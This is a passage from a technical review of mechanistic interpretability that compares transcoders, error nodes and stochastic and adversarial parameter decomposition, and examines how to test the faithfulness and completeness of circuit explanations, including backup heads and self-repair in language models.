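The two-neuron layer's transcoder shows that an error node can correct the output on one input without correcting the response to changes in that input. On the input (0, 1), the layer produces (0, 1) and the transcoder produces (1, 2), so the error node is (−1, −1) and adding it makes the output correct. If the input then increases to (0, 2) while the error node stays fixed, as in a perturbation test, the layer produces (0, 2). The transcoder produces (2, 4), which the error node brings to (1, 3).

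Recomputing the error for the new input requires running the original layer again, so the explanation would rely on the layer it was supposed to explain. The remainder doesn't need to be recomputed. The subcomponents and remainder sum to the layer's weight matrix, so together they give the right output on both inputs.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues require the remainder to be removable along with any mix of the other unneeded components. There is no such requirement for error nodes. Switching them all off leaves the plain replacement model, whose top token matched the original model's half the time.

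That figure isn't directly comparable with the small rise in loss that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues measured without the remainder, because the models, prompts and measures all differ, and their test kept every subcomponent on. A fair comparison would run both methods on one model with similar limits on active parts. Still, a researcher can delete the remainder and measure the effect on any input without consulting the original weights again.

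### Zero error from the wrong computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, and any interpretable set of directions that reconstructs the activation is a valid description. A transcoder describes a computation, and different computations can give the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks that he and others underestimated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. The move had seemed to lose little, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on its measures, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

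Olah built a small example. The target layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, with many of the numbers set to zero, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons as its latents. Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data: $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. With p making up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a latent that detects p and outputs p:

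$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, for instance, this latent outputs exactly p when the input is p, because $p\cdot x$ is then 3, and outputs nothing when only one of the three numbers is 1. The latents for the three separate numbers also changed so that they stayed off when the input was p.

The target layer does nothing special with p. The transcoder memorised it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, and the output is just as accurate. When Olah varied the strength of the penalty and the frequency of p, memorisation depended on their product. Reconstruction error can't detect the problem, since the output on p is correct. Finding memorised inputs in a real model's transcoder wouldn't prove the transcoder unfaithful, because real models probably do memorise some of their training data, and a faithful transcoder should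 show it.

The difference does appear when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the target layer's first output rises to 1.1 and the others stay at 1. The memorising latent raises all three to 1.1. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, records such responses. For the three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

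Olah therefore proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss. Computing them in full would take a lot of compute for a large model, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same answer on average. In the toy example, this removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three numbers were still slightly off.

Olah presents these results as preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder could match the Jacobian by using latents that have large weights but are barely active, which affect the slopes but add little to the penalty. A perfect match also may not be desirable, because if a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small responses that are only side effects of superposition.

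Matching Jacobians on the training data also doesn't guarantee that a transcoder matches the layer on other inputs. The two-neuron layer's transcoder has the same Jacobian as the layer on every mixture of a name and a date, because all the neurons and latents are on and both maps are linear there. The penalty would be zero on these mixtures, but the transcoder would still be wrong on (0, 1).

### Skipping a step

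Olah notes that transcoders predicting one MLP at a time can't differ too much from the model's method, because they have to produce the right intermediate results at every layer. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a small network that computes a logical formula in known steps. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour.

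Suppose a model's first MLP computes feature B from feature A, and its second computes feature C from B. A cross-layer latent can read A and write both B and C directly. It reconstructs both MLPs' outputs perfectly as long as A, B and C always occur together in the data. But if someone removed B, the latent would still write C, while the model's second MLP would not.

The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* favours this shortcut. It depends on a latent's strength multiplied by the combined length of everything the latent writes. Two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to a different layer have a total length of 2, while a single latent that writes both vectors has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4. The penalty also flattens out for large values, so using a single latent can lower the penalty by nearly half.

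*Circuit Tracing* describes a possible case of an unfaithful graph in a language model. On a prompt that matches capitals to countries, single-layer transcoders show a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder reduces it to latents in the first layer. The reduced graph is much easier to read, but it hides that Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other, so it would be unfaithful if the model itself relies on that reinforcement.

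### The criteria that reconstruction error addresses

Of the measures above, the rise in loss when reconstructions replace activations comes closest to testing behavioural faithfulness, though it is approximate and covers only the text used for the test. Squared error is weaker evidence because its effect on the output depends on which directions later layers use. L0 relates to minimality. Parameter faithfulness doesn't apply because a dictionary's weights aren't meant to add up to the model's.

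Reconstruction error does not test completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense. Suppose a model has a main route to an answer and a backup that is inactive while the main route works. Leaving the backup out of a transcoder's latents does not increase reconstruction error on ordinary text, because there is no backup activity to reconstruct. The omission shows up only when someone ablates the main route in both the original model and the replacement model, since the original can still answer and the replacement can't.

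## How can one test that the mechanism is right, not only the output?

An explanation can reproduce a model's output on every known input and still contain no information about how the model works. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Each training example gets an invented low-rank component that gives the target model's output on that example and is marked as used only there. One last component equals the target weights minus the sum of the invented ones and is never marked as used.

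This decomposition meets nearly every requirement discussed so far. The last component makes the sum exact. On each training example, only one component is active. It has low rank and gives the right output by itself, so the reconstruction error is zero. But apart from the final subtraction, one could build the decomposition from a list of the model's inputs and outputs without looking at the weights, and it explains nothing about inputs that aren't on the list.

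### Every set that contains the active set

The three-matrix split of the two-neuron layer, from the discussion of APD, is a lookup table with two entries. Call its matrices N (for names), D (for dates) and R (the rest):

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}}_{N}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}}_{D}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-3&-1\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{R}$$

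On a name, the active set is N. Four sets of components contain it:

| Components present | Output on a name |
|---|---|
| N | (2, 4) |
| N, D and R | (2, 4) |
| N and D | (6, 6) |
| N and R | (0, 2) |

A test of behavioural faithfulness compares only the first two rows, the active set and the full model, which agree. Braun and colleagues require all the rows to agree. They call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if, on any input, every set of components that contains the active set gives the same output. The split into A and B passes because B contributes nothing on a name.

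If two components cancel each other, so that we can remove both together but neither alone, the condition counts both as used. The lookup table can therefore meet the condition if we mark D and R as used on names. But a name then needs three components, while the split into A and B needs only one. So the condition allows lookup tables but makes them score worse on minimality.

The condition must be paired with minimality, because it is trivial to satisfy alone. If every component counts as used, the only set that contains the active set is the full set of components, which is the target model itself. The split by rows passes this way when both neurons are marked as used on every input.

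This test of mechanism still looks only at outputs, but it is demanding because many altered models have to agree. The components can also be partly present, so the condition covers a region of weight space, with the target model at one corner and the active set alone at the opposite corner.

### Random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025 as a successor to APD, tests a random sample of these altered models during training. For each subcomponent $c$ and input $x$, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

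$$m_c(x,r)=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\sim\mathcal U(0,1)$$

and runs the model with the weights

$$W'(x,r)=\sum_c m_c(x,r)\,\vec U_c\vec V_c^{\top}$$

If the importance is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If the importance is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.95 is a claim that one can remove up to 5 per cent of the subcomponent without changing the output.

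Suppose the lookup table gives N an importance of 1 on names, and D and R an importance of 0. Before the ReLU, the masked layer then produces

$$(2,4)+(r_D-r_R)\,(4,2)$$

This is right only if $r_D$ and $r_R$ are equal, which almost never happens with random draws. They differ by a third on average, which shifts the output by about (1.3, 0.7). With the split into A and B, the masked output is (2, 4) for every draw.

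SPD's full loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{random}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p$$

The first term is APD's penalty on the difference between the sum and the target weights. The second measures how far the masked model's output is from the target model's, and one random draw per training step was enough. The third does the same with masks in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last pushes the importances towards zero, because otherwise the auxiliary network could predict 1 for everything. This last term also removes the need to guess in advance how many components an input uses, the number $k$ that made APD so hard to tune.

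Another benefit of the masks is that they let the predictor force a subcomponent to stay on but not to stay off. If the importances themselves served as the masks, a powerful predictor could work out the model's answer itself and switch on only the subcomponent that writes it. The subcomponents would then just be a list of possible answers. This is a realistic worry for larger models. Braun and colleagues later trained a predictor for a 67-million-parameter model, and the predictor's published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model has. They report that almost perfect output from the active set alone is trivial to get if one trains for it, and that getting it would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the computation.

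### What random masks improved

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the same small networks as APD. In the model that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD's subcomponents matched the directions of the true weight columns to three decimal places and were 99 per cent as long. In the model with 40 features in ten dimensions, they were 101 per cent as long. APD's components had been 7 to 11 per cent too short, probably because its simplicity loss penalised large singular values, which shrinks the weights, whereas SPD penalises only the predicted importances.

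They also made the first of these models harder to decompose by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, between the two steps. A transcoder given more latents could keep splitting this matrix into finer pieces, each for a narrower kind of input. SPD had many subcomponents available but found only two for this matrix, the fewest that can sum to a rank-two matrix. It also still found the five columns of the other matrix, whereas APD failed on this model.

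The network with a hundred functions is a less clear success. Both methods found one part per function in the matrix that feeds the 50 neurons. In the matrix that takes the neurons' outputs, APD also found about a hundred parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents. Nearly all of these were in use on every input, which suggests a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's answer came from a poor choice of $k$. But they didn't know beforehand which answer to expect, so this result can't count as recovering a known mechanism. It does show that two reasonable-looking decompositions can describe the same matrix very differently.

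SPD also handled a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. In the multi-layer versions, the results still depended on the random starting values for training.

### Cheating on two sentences

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs Smith) extended SPD to transformers. Its first target was a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. The model reads 64 tokens, in which a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end. It has to output the token that followed the special token's first appearance. This takes two steps. The first layer's head marks the token that comes just after the special token, and the second layer's head lets the final position find that token and copy it.

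SPD recovered both steps. It used a single subcomponent in five of the six attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the copied token. The decomposed model's answers almost exactly matched the original's, so comparing final outputs alone would not have revealed that the attention patterns differed in the first layer. The divergence there was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This mismatch may be harmless, since only one position's attention in the first layer matters for the answer.

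They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". This produced something close to the lookup table without anyone constructing it. The two sentences use only a small part of the model, so training could put new mechanisms into components that the original model left unused. It often kept many subcomponents active in the last layer and very few elsewhere. For the golf sentence, a handful of subcomponents in the last layer could produce the answer directly, so the decomposition used few subcomponents but did not reflect the original model's mechanisms.

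SPD's usual losses did not prevent this, so the researchers added losses that replace randomly selected layers and leave the others as they are in the target model. An invented mechanism that depends on matching changes in other layers may then fail, because some of those layers keep their original weights. With these losses, SPD found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. Two in the first MLP responded only to parts of Kobe Bryant's name. Suppressing their directions in the original model made "basketball" much less likely and had far less effect on other facts.

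However, a successful edit doesn't prove that a researcher has found where the model stores a fact. In the Kobe Bryant example, Christensen and Riggs Smith deleted the whole MLP at the layer where editing the fact works best. The model could still answer, so they concluded that the fact wasn't stored there. They can't use this check on the first MLP, where their own subcomponents are, because deleting that layer breaks the model entirely. They acknowledge that their evidence of faithfulness comes largely from ablations.

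### Why random masks miss the worst case

Random masks usually reveal a flaw that shows up under most masks, like the one in the two-entry lookup table, but they can miss a flaw that shows up only when many subcomponents are off together.

Suppose a model has 1,000 subcomponents that each add 0.01 to a signal, and a later part that checks only whether the signal is above 4. With all of them on, the signal is 10. A decomposition might mark all 1,000 as unimportant. Random masks leave each one half on, on average, so the signal is close to 5 and almost never leaves the range from 4.7 to 5.3. The output is then correct on practically every draw. Switching all 1,000 off drops the signal to 0 and changes the output. The model therefore needs these subcomponents, but testing with random masks would almost never reveal it.

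Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds a search for the masks that most increase the divergence between the two models' outputs. It repeatedly computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to each $r_c$, moves each $r_c$ in the direction that increases the divergence, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The importances still set the lower limits of the masks, so the search can switch off only what has been assigned low importance.

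A full search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD updates the masks three times per batch and carries them over to the next batch. To evaluate the finished decomposition, Braun and colleagues start a fresh search on each batch and use more updates, in case training has caused the carried-over search to get stuck on masks that do little damage to the output. VPD also keeps the random masks, with equal weight in the loss, mainly because they stop training from stalling early on.

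Braun and colleagues trained a second decomposition in the same way but without the adversarial loss. The adversarial loss helped most when the values of $r$ were small, so that the unimportant subcomponents were nearly off. One would expect this if training with random masks alone lets a decomposition depend on those subcomponents being partly on, as in the example with 1,000 pieces. Without the adversarial loss, a search could also find masks that made the output worse than random.

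The adversarial search also seemed to matter when Braun and colleagues worked out which subcomponents the prediction on an individual prompt depends on. In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post announcing the work, they say this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. Many of those methods learn a mask and use it directly as the ablation. They think the resulting subnetworks are very unlikely to survive an adversarial search, but they have not measured this.

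### How the language model's decomposition holds up

For the 67-million-parameter model, Braun and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the masked model and the target model. It is zero when the two give every token the same probability. They used 128 sequences of 512 tokens and varied the number of updates in the search:

| Updates in the search | Divergence from the target model |
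|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the target model's most likely tokens typically keep about 44 per cent of their probability, and at 3.84 they keep about 2 per cent. The last two values are worse than those of a model that gives all 50,277 tokens equal probability, whose divergence would be at most 10.8. The masked model gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the search changed only parts that the decomposition had marked as wholly or partly unnecessary.

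For comparison, random masks on randomly selected weight matrices gave a divergence of 0.24. So the decomposition is fairly robust on average and against a short search, but a long search breaks it completely. Like the greedy search for damaging sets of heads in the name circuit, this search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Braun and colleagues describe their search as relatively primitive, and a better one might do the same damage in fewer updates.

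By the strict definition, then, the decomposition is not mechanistically faithful. How serious that is depends on what one wants the condition for.

### Combining explanations

A researcher who explains one prediction at a time would like to put the explanations together. Suppose the components in $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. If the condition holds, using both sets at once works for both inputs:

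$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th component. The result follows directly from the definition, because the combined set contains $S_1$ and also contains $S_2$.

In the two-neuron layer, A explains names and B explains dates, and together they are the layer itself. The lookup table's explanations do not combine. N gives the right output on names and D on dates, but

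$$N+D=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

produces (6, 6) for both. Each explanation is correct in isolation, and together they describe a layer that can't tell a name from a date.

Braun and colleagues hope to explain single predictions first, then combine those explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets or choosing pronouns, and eventually reverse engineer the whole model. They say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

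### How much robustness is enough?

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an unrestricted search can find a combination of removals whose individually harmless effects add up. In the earlier example of 100 unused mechanisms whose small effects cancel, the worst combination of removals shifts the output by 0.5, while random masks typically shift it by about 0.03.

In general, with $n$ such mechanisms of size $\varepsilon$,

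$$\text{worst shift}=\frac{n\varepsilon}{2},\qquad \text{typical random shift}\approx\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}}$$

For 10,000 mechanisms, the worst-case shift is 50 and the typical shift is about 0.3. This gap grows with the number of mechanisms, so a strict test becomes harder to pass for larger models even if their decompositions are just as good.

Braun and colleagues want the search to find flaws that affect many inputs, not noise that happens to line up on one, so in the evaluation the search must use the same values of $r$ for all 128 sequences. They give the example of someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. The edited model should behave as before on everything else. This edit is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated text. If it did, it would spoil the output on that text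 and few others, whereas a systematic flaw in the decomposition could spoil the output on many.

The divergence of 40.2 comes from this restricted search, so noise on single sequences cannot easily explain it. But 128 sequences may not be enough to rule noise out, since the search can adjust the masks of 38,912 subcomponents. One could test this by applying the masks from one batch to new text. If they also did damage there, the flaw would be systematic.

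The test may also be too strict because VPD works with rank-one subcomponents. Suppose two subcomponents belong to one component and cancel each other on inputs where the component isn't needed. Removing both is harmless, but the search can remove one and keep the other, which undoes the cancellation. VPD groups subcomponents into components only after training, so the search can't use the grouping to remove them together. Braun and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

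They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone might actually make when studying or editing the model, on the inputs where they might make them. This standard is sensible for a single edit, which the researcher can test directly, but it is harder to apply to the larger goal of combining explanations, because nobody knows in advance which sets of subcomponents will come up. One of their ideas for a better search addresses this by concentrating on the subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch. Combining explanations produces roughly these sets, so robustness to them would matter more than robustness to arbitrary masks. They also suspect that substantially more robustness is possible than they have achieved so far.

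### Changing what each layer receives

Besides using masks, one can vary the conditions by changing the input to the replaced parts, which works for transcoders as well as for parameter decompositions. When transcoders replace all four MLPs in the 67-million-parameter model, each can receive either the original model's residual stream or one that includes the errors of earlier transcoders. If every transcoder reproduced its MLP's computation exactly, both inputs would give the same output.

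Braun and colleagues trained transcoders under each condition, using the model's final output as the training signal, and then tested them under both. The table shows how much the loss rose above the target model's, with the best result for matching conditions:

| Trained on | Tested under the same condition | Tested under the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original residual stream | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
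| Residual stream with earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

Each transcoder had learned to compensate for the typical errors of the others, and this compensation did harm once those errors changed. A test under matching conditions would not have revealed this, and it would have favoured the transcoders that compensate best. Transcoders are usually trained to match each MLP's output separately, which leaves less room for such compensation.

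VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. The best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained under but did far worse under others. The comparison somewhat favours VPD, because its training masks random selections of weight matrices and so includes situations much like both tests, though one can fairly count that as an advantage of the method. A transcoder trained under varied conditions might also be more stable.

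### Would a second run find the same parts?

If there is one correct set of mechanisms, a good method should find it from any random initialization. Braun and colleagues compared VPD runs that differed only in initialization, using the same kind of matched cosine similarity as the earlier comparisons of dictionaries. The similarity was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read from and 0.48 for the directions they write to, up from about 0.13 for both before training. For whole rank-one pieces, which match only if both directions do, it was 0.28, up from 0.01.

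The runs agree much more than chance, but they are far from finding the same parts. Transcoders trained in the usual way agree more, scoring 0.81 for single-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they fall to 0.44 and 0.35. The training signal seems to account for much of the difference. A method that has to match every intermediate activation has less freedom than one that only has to match the final output.

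High agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation mechanistically faithful, since two transcoders can learn the same shortcut. Low agreement might mean that training hasn't found the right decomposition. It might also mean, as Braun and colleagues suggest, that neural networks are so redundant that there is no single right decomposition, only a range of equally faithful ones. The two-neuron layer is too simple to have this problem. Nobody has yet produced a decomposition of a real language model that survives a long adversarial search, so it is too early to say how many such decompositions exist.

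## Does an explanation include everything the model could use?

People can mean three things by calling an explanation complete. The first is that it accounts for all of a model's weights or activations, as an exact sum does for the decomposed weights and as error nodes do for the activations on one prompt. The second is that its list of active parts includes every part that would matter if someone knocked out others. The third is that the data behind it cover the inputs people care about. Wang and colleagues defined completeness only in the second sense.

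"Interpretability in the Wild" introduces completeness with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins their results with an OR, so either circuit alone gives the right answer. An explanation that includes only one circuit is faithful, but a complete explanation must include both, because the model uses both.

### Knockouts inside and outside the active set

Parameter decomposition has no completeness test, and mechanistic faithfulness can't replace one. Completeness concerns removing parts inside the active set, while mechanistic faithfulness concerns removing parts outside it. Under these definitions, neither property implies the other, as two small examples show.

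Suppose two mechanisms contribute $a$ and $b$ to a signal, and the next step can't pass on more than 1:

$$\text{output}=\min(1,\,a+b),\qquad a=b=1$$

If the active set is {a}, removing b, wholly or partly, leaves the output at 1, so {a} is mechanistically faithful. But the explanation is incomplete, because removing a leaves it empty and its output becomes 0, while the model still has b and outputs 1.

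Now suppose that two mechanisms cancel:

$$\text{output}=c+a-b,\qquad a=b=c=1$$

If the active set is {c}, the explanation outputs 1, as the model does. After c is removed, the explanation outputs 0 and the model outputs $a-b=0$, so {c} is complete. But removing b alone raises the model's output to 2, so {c} is not mechanistically faithful.

| What runs | min(1, a + b), active set {a} | c + a − b, active set {c} |
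|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1 | 1 |
| The active set alone | 1 | 1 |
| The model without b | 1 | 2 |
| The model without the active set | 1 | 0 |
| The explanation without the active set | 0 | 0 |

An explanation can pass both tests and still miss something. Consider $c+(1-c)(a-b)$, again with all three variables equal to 1 and {c} as the active set. While c is present, a and b have no effect, and removing c gives 0 in both the explanation and the model. But removing both c and b from the model gives 1. Ruling out such cases would require removing parts inside and outside the active set at the same time.

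### Why minimality drops a duplicate

When training chooses the active set in the redundant example, a penalty on the number of active parts favours listing only a or only b, because {a}, {b} and {a, b} all give the right output under every permitted mask. The penalty that Bushnaq and colleagues use in SPD pushes training to mark as many subcomponents as possible as removable, including a duplicate.

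Causal importances can also be fractions. For the output to stay at 1 under every mask, the importances of a and b must add up to at least 1. Suppose the penalty is $\sum_c |g_c|^p$. At $p=\tfrac12$, importances of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while two importances of one half give about 1.4. At $p=1$ the two penalties are equal, and at $p=2$ the even split has the lower penalty. Setting both importances to 1 always gives a penalty of 2, so it never minimizes the penalty.

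A decomposition that sums exactly to the model's weights still contains b, regardless of b's importance. The weights for b could be in a subcomponent that matters on other inputs, in one that hardly ever matters, or in the remainder. But someone who reads only the active set would not learn that b exists.

A transcoder, which is a type of sparse dictionary, is trained to match an MLP's output, so it has to reproduce b's contribution too if b is an active part of that MLP. The problem returns when a researcher decides which latents belong in a circuit. Removing either a or b alone doesn't change the output, and the gradient of the output is zero for both, so a method that scores one part at a time could leave out both.

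In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace incompleteness to OR gates like this one, which standard circuit-finding methods often detect only in part. They add that methods that don't guarantee completeness can return different circuits on different runs. That makes sense here, because {a} and {b} score equally well on every measure the method uses.

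### A preliminary test on parameter decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether their targeted method misses redundant mechanisms, and they say that full-data decomposition hasn't addressed the problem either. They expect the problem wherever several mechanisms feed the same saturated softmax, the step that turns scores into attention or word probabilities. Once one score is far ahead of the others, raising it further has almost no effect, like the cap at 1 in the example. The problem may be worse for targeted decomposition than for full-data decomposition, because the targeted method moves every mechanism it classifies as inactive into its uninterpreted catch-all component.

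They removed each active subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a circuit containing only the active subcomponents. If the full model has a duplicate outside the circuit, the removal should damage the full model less than the circuit. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the divergence from the original output by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the circuit. This is in effect Wang and colleagues' completeness test with one part removed at a time.

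To check that the test works, they trained a small transformer with two attention layers to copy a number. During training they randomly switched off each layer's contribution 40 per cent of the time, always keeping at least one, so that both layers had to learn the whole task. This resembles dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as the cause of the backup heads. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test detected the omission.

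The results on language models were mixed. The decomposition of a 12-layer model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", seemed to include everything relevant. This fits an editing experiment on the same model, in which removing the subcomponents specific to one completion suppressed it completely. If the catch-all component had contained a full duplicate of them, the model would still have produced the completion. The decomposition targeted at CSS showed some evidence of redundant mechanisms in the catch-all.

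This test can detect a hidden mechanism only when the duplicate compensates almost fully for the removed part. Otherwise, the removal disrupts the full model and the two divergences are no longer comparable. Vigouroux and Sharkey say the test therefore applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents. Removing one part at a time also can't reveal a third copy when the active set already contains two, because the second copy takes over in both the circuit and the model. Such cases occur, as the name circuit's many backup heads show.

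Whether a missing duplicate matters depends on what the explanation is for. The set {a} predicts the intact model's output as well as {a, b} does, although crediting a rather than b is arbitrary. Unlearning aims to erase every copy of a fact. If an explanation lists only one copy, someone could delete that copy and wrongly conclude that the fact is gone.

### Scoring the model without the circuit

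An earlier shortcut for testing completeness needs no search over subsets. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from dictionary latents and error nodes in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". With $m(C)$ as the average score when everything outside circuit C takes its average value, they define faithfulness as

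$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. To measure completeness, they compute the same fraction for $M\setminus C$, the model with the circuit removed. The ideal value is 0, meaning that whatever is left can't do the task.

This test checks Wang and colleagues' condition for only one choice of K, the whole circuit, which is also the only case Gao and Gao's results covered. It catches the redundant example, since the model without {a} still scores 1. But it can miss a backup that shares a part with the circuit. Suppose the output is $d\cdot\min(1,a+b)$, with $d=1$ and {a, d} as the circuit. Removing the whole circuit from the model gives 0, because b has no effect without d, so the circuit looks complete. But when only a is removed, the circuit gives 0 and the model still gives 1, so the circuit is incomplete. This could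 easily happen in a deep network, where many routes pass through the same early layers.

Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on the task by removing only a few of the circuit's latents, even with every error node still in place. The error nodes therefore could not do the task without those latents. When the circuit was made of neurons instead, they had to remove hundreds to get the same result.

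The circuits still depended on the error nodes. Although the errors accounted for only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in activations, removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. A good completeness score on this measure therefore means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit, which may include error nodes that nobody has interpreted. It doesn't mean that the interpreted latents can do the task by themselves.

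### Self-repair beyond the name circuit

Backup heads are one case of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for the loss of earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an entire attention layer was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after removing single heads, on ordinary training text and across several model families and sizes. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

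Some self-repair comes from rescaling alone, without any hidden part. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. If a head contributes (3, 4) to a stream of (6, 8), removing the head leaves (3, 4). Dividing either stream by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), so the removal has no effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

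In other cases, the part that appears to repair the damage was already cancelling some of the removed part's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave like this. A decomposition should be able to find such a neuron, because removing only the neuron raises the logit from 0.3 to 1. A mechanistically faithful active set must include the neuron, and the set containing both the head and the neuron is complete.

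Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is opposition of this kind. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this core signal, they scaled its strength, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway between its values for a true and a false version of the statement) to −1 (its value for the opposite version). The contribution of a later part $r$ to the answer roughly followed a straight line:

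$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 parts the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the core signal weakened. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. The share of parts with negative slopes may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts in the four larger models by whether they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

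Even if they are right, a decomposition can miss such a part. Suppose $\text{own}_r=0.5$ and $\gamma_r=-0.5$. The part contributes 0 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and 0.5 when λ is 0. The slope existed before any intervention, but a masking test gives no reason to list the part because it has no effect on the intact model's answer.

### Finding parts that matter only after damage

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that in some models, a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed from the intact model, so no score based on these can distinguish them.

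To fix this, they measure the effect of removing each part twice, once with a chosen main set present and once with it removed, and rank the parts by how much the effect grows. In the redundant example, removing b changes nothing while a is present, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once a is gone. Removing an irrelevant part changes nothing either time.

In GPT-2 small, they took the three Name Mover Heads as the main set and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Adding the top-ranked heads to the incomplete circuit roughly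 halved its incompleteness on their measure, from 0.47 to 0.24.

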